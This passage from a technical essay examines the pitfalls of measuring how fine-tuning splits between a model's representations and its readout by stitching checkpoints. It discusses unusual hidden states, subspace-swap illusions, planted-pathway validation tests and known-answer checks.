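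An adapter trained on the task to connect two checkpoints works much like a probe. Suppose one entry of the hidden state records whether the subject is plural, but the output matrix does not use that entry. The adapter can copy the information into an entry that the matrix does use, and the hybrid will then choose the right verb even if neither checkpoint could.

Fitting the adapter to the hidden states has the opposite problem. If the adapter converted B's hidden states into A's perfectly, A's readout would produce the same outputs as in A, and the representation effect would be zero whatever training had changed. An adapter can help test whether information survived, but the effects should be measured using hybrids without one.

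### Hidden states the readout has never met

Even with matching coordinates, A's readout may receive hidden states from B that are unlike any that A produces. Economists have a similar problem when one group has traits that nobody in the other group has. If no women in the data work in a certain job, a regression can still predict what women would earn there, but the data can't confirm the prediction.

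*Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (Ñopo, 2008) avoids such predictions by comparing men and women only where both groups include people with the same traits, which is called the common support. The method splits the wage gap into four parts. Two are the usual explained and unexplained parts, computed only for people in the common support. The other two account for the men without a match and the women without a match. Suppose 20% of men have jobs that no woman in the data has, and these men earn 10 more on average than the other men. They raise the men's average by 2, which the method counts as a separate part of the gap.

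We could do the same with prompts, reporting separately those where B's hidden state resembles A's states. Deciding what counts as similar is hard in a space with thousands of dimensions, and so is telling whether a difference affects the readout.

An unfamiliar hidden state is less of a concern at the output matrix. Each entry of the state adds its value times its weight to the logit, whatever the other entries are, so an unusual state can't switch anything on, as it can in a readout with several layers. Suppose one of A's later neurons stays off until a feature exceeds 5, and in A the feature never exceeds 4. Training can't correct what this neuron would do, because the neuron never affects A's output. If B raises the feature to 7, the neuron turns on in the hybrid, and its arbitrary effect is counted as part of the representation effect.

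In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a departure from normal states pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway like this one, and harmless if the later layers ignore it. They stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is used to support. The hybrid in the example correctly shows what A's readout does with B's state, but it would be wrong to conclude that either real checkpoint uses that neuron for the behavior.

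They also show that unusual states are hard to avoid when an experiment replaces only part of a hidden state. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Hybrids that swap single features or neurons therefore need more care than those that swap the whole state.

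### A partial swap can create its own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how replacing a hidden state's component along one direction can give a false result. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second entry would change the output if it varied, but it is always 0. The output is therefore the same for plural and singular subjects.

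Suppose a singular prompt has state (−1, 0) and a plural prompt has state (1, 0). Replacing the whole singular state with the plural one gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. Replacing only its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which raises the output by 1 and makes that direction appear to carry the subject's number to the output.

A feature's estimated share could be wrong for the same reason, so swapping one feature is worth comparing with swapping the whole state. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the main hidden state passed between layers are less prone to this illusion than swaps inside a layer's feed-forward block.

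Later layers can also hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over when another component stops working. They cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that originally contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3. A hybrid may therefore behave normally because later layers compensated for a damaged part, which is a reason to swap in both directions.

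### Distance is a poor warning sign

One possible check is to measure how far an inserted state lies from the readout's normal states and discard the hybrid if it is too far. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does something similar. It flags a state if its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction, exceeds 2. If replacing the state also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, the library classifies the departure as pernicious.

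There are two reasons to be careful with this rule. First, in a space with $d$ dimensions, the typical distance of a normal state is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 32 for 1,000 dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every state unless the distance is rescaled. Second, we would expect a large effect when the new representation matters.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures against known answers. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. Each pathway stayed off on every test prompt but could turn on when an experiment changed a hidden state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which experiments had reached the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

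They scored each warning sign by how often it ranked one of these false successes above a genuine success, where guessing would give 50%. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 21% and 46%. Neither exceeded 62% on any task. False successes were often closer to the normal states than genuine ones were, perhaps because a small change was enough to turn on a planted pathway. Scores for the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 28% to 82%.

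A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of every later neuron in runs that gave the same answer, reran the experiment with each neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the logit margin disappeared. The test scored 82% to 100% when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 39% to 70% on the three larger models. A more elaborate version raised the score to 73% to 85% in most of those cases but stayed at chance in one.

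In the unmodified models, none of the successful experiments that replaced a whole hidden state depended strongly on neurons outside their ranges. This is reassuring, but the same test detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that came from unusual combinations. The inserted states also came from the same model on another prompt, and states from another checkpoint could be less like those the model normally produces.

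Experiments that used optimization were more suspect. When Liu and Chen searched for the direction whose replacement best produced the desired answer, 81 to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly from planted pathways when those pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. An adapter trained on a task might find similar shortcuts.

The range test should be easy to adapt to hybrids. We would record the range of each neuron's activation in A's later layers when A runs normally, keep the neurons within those ranges when the layers receive B's state, and recompute the four-way comparison. If most of an effect disappeared, it would depend on activity outside A's normal range. We couldn't dismiss the effect on that basis alone, because B may have made a genuine feature stronger than it ever was in A.

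### Hybrids outside the range of both parents

In Laubrock's study of authorship judgments, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids did reliably better or worse than both real models. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus hybrid with its bottom eight layers fine-tuned scored below the fine-tuned model, and it put only 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% and 83% for the real models. The hybrid with only the first layer fine-tuned had a sensitivity $d'$ of 0.73, well above the base model's 0.43.

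To find out whether stitching itself was the cause, Laubrock repeated it on a judgment that fine-tuning had changed little, the truth of statements about various facts:

| | Apertus, summaries | Apertus, facts | OLMo 2, summaries | OLMo 2, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrids reliably outside the range** | 6 of 18 | 0 of 14 | 4 of 18 | 1 of 14 |
| **Largest distance outside** | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

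Stitching evidently doesn't disturb every judgment. But Laubrock points out that this control is weak, because the models judged the facts well ($d'$ between 1.37 and 1.78) and the summaries close to chance. A small disturbance can reorder texts that a model barely distinguishes without changing its clear judgments. A better control would test a judgment that is also near chance and that fine-tuning left unchanged, but Laubrock did not run one.

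A hybrid outside the range can still be valid. In the earlier example where a feature rose from 2 to 4 and its weight fell from 2 to 1, both checkpoints had a margin of 4, while the hybrids had margins of 8 and 2. Those values follow from two real changes in opposite directions. The rotated checkpoints at the start of this section also had hybrids outside the range, even though the two checkpoints behaved identically. We need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as whether the hybrid still predicts ordinary text and gives most of its probability to the answer words.

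### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check a decomposition is to apply it to a pair of checkpoints whose differences we already know. Some pairs are cheap to make:

| How to make B from A | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Rotate all hidden states and adjust the weights to match** | Every effect is zero after alignment | The alignment doesn't recover the rotation |
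| **Fine-tune with the readout frozen** | Readout effect and interaction are zero | Alignment has moved a change into the readout |
| **Fine-tune only the readout** | Representation effect and interaction are zero | The checkpoints received different prompts |
| **Change a feature and its readout weight by known amounts** | The values calculated in advance | The method misses or mislabels part of the change |

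Many existing models already meet the condition in the second row when the boundary is at the output matrix. LoRA often adapts only the attention and feed-forward blocks, as in Laubrock's training study, and leaves the output matrix unchanged. If the final normalization counts as part of the readout, it must also stay frozen.

A direct swap without alignment passes this test automatically, because swapping two identical matrices changes nothing. The test is more useful for indirect methods, such as one that credits the readout whenever the gap between a probe and the model's output closes. Crediting the readout would be wrong if its matrix was frozen.

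The third row requires a model with separate input and output matrices.

We can't use the frozen tests to check whether a readout reacts badly to unfamiliar states, because one part of the network is the same in both checkpoints, so every hybrid is identical to one of the two real models. To check this, we could follow Liu and Chen and plant a pathway in A's upper layers that stays off for A's states but turns on for some of B's. We could then measure the pathway's exact effect by running the hybrid with it on and off, and see whether our checks detect it. But as Liu and Chen say of their own pathways, success on planted cases doesn't show how often such pathways occur naturally.

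### Swapping a part and training without changing it

Even a valid hybrid doesn't show what would have happened under different training. If a swap shows that the readout accounts for 75% of an improvement, it doesn't follow that freezing the readout during training would have prevented most of that improvement.

In the example with margins of 2, 3, 4 and 6, the readout accounts for 3 of the 4 points gained if A is the reference. But if the weight had stayed at 1 from the start, training could have raised the feature further:

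| | Feature | Weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint A** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Checkpoint B, normal training** | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **B's representation with A's readout** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Possible result of training with the readout frozen** | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Possible result of training with the representation frozen** | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Here, training reaches the same margin with either part frozen. Neither part was necessary for the improvement, although the shares add up to 100%.

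The result of training with one part frozen also depends on what the network can learn. If something in the lower layers kept the feature from rising above 3, training with the readout frozen would reach a margin of only 3. The four combinations of A and B would still give the same margins as before, so no formula that uses only those four numbers could distinguish the two cases.

Each part's learning depends on the other because the slope of the margin $h\cdot u$ with respect to the hidden state $h$ is $u$, and its slope with respect to the output weights $u$ is $h$. Freezing or slowing one part therefore changes the updates to the other from the first few steps. This is why the hidden states also changed when He and colleagues varied the output matrix's learning rate. Likewise, when Lan and colleagues froze the first layer of an image classifier, the other layers learned differently.

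A share therefore describes two finished checkpoints. A developer can use it to see what putting A's readout into B would do. To decide whether to freeze the readout in the next training run, the developer has to train the model with and without freezing it, preferably several times, and compare the results.
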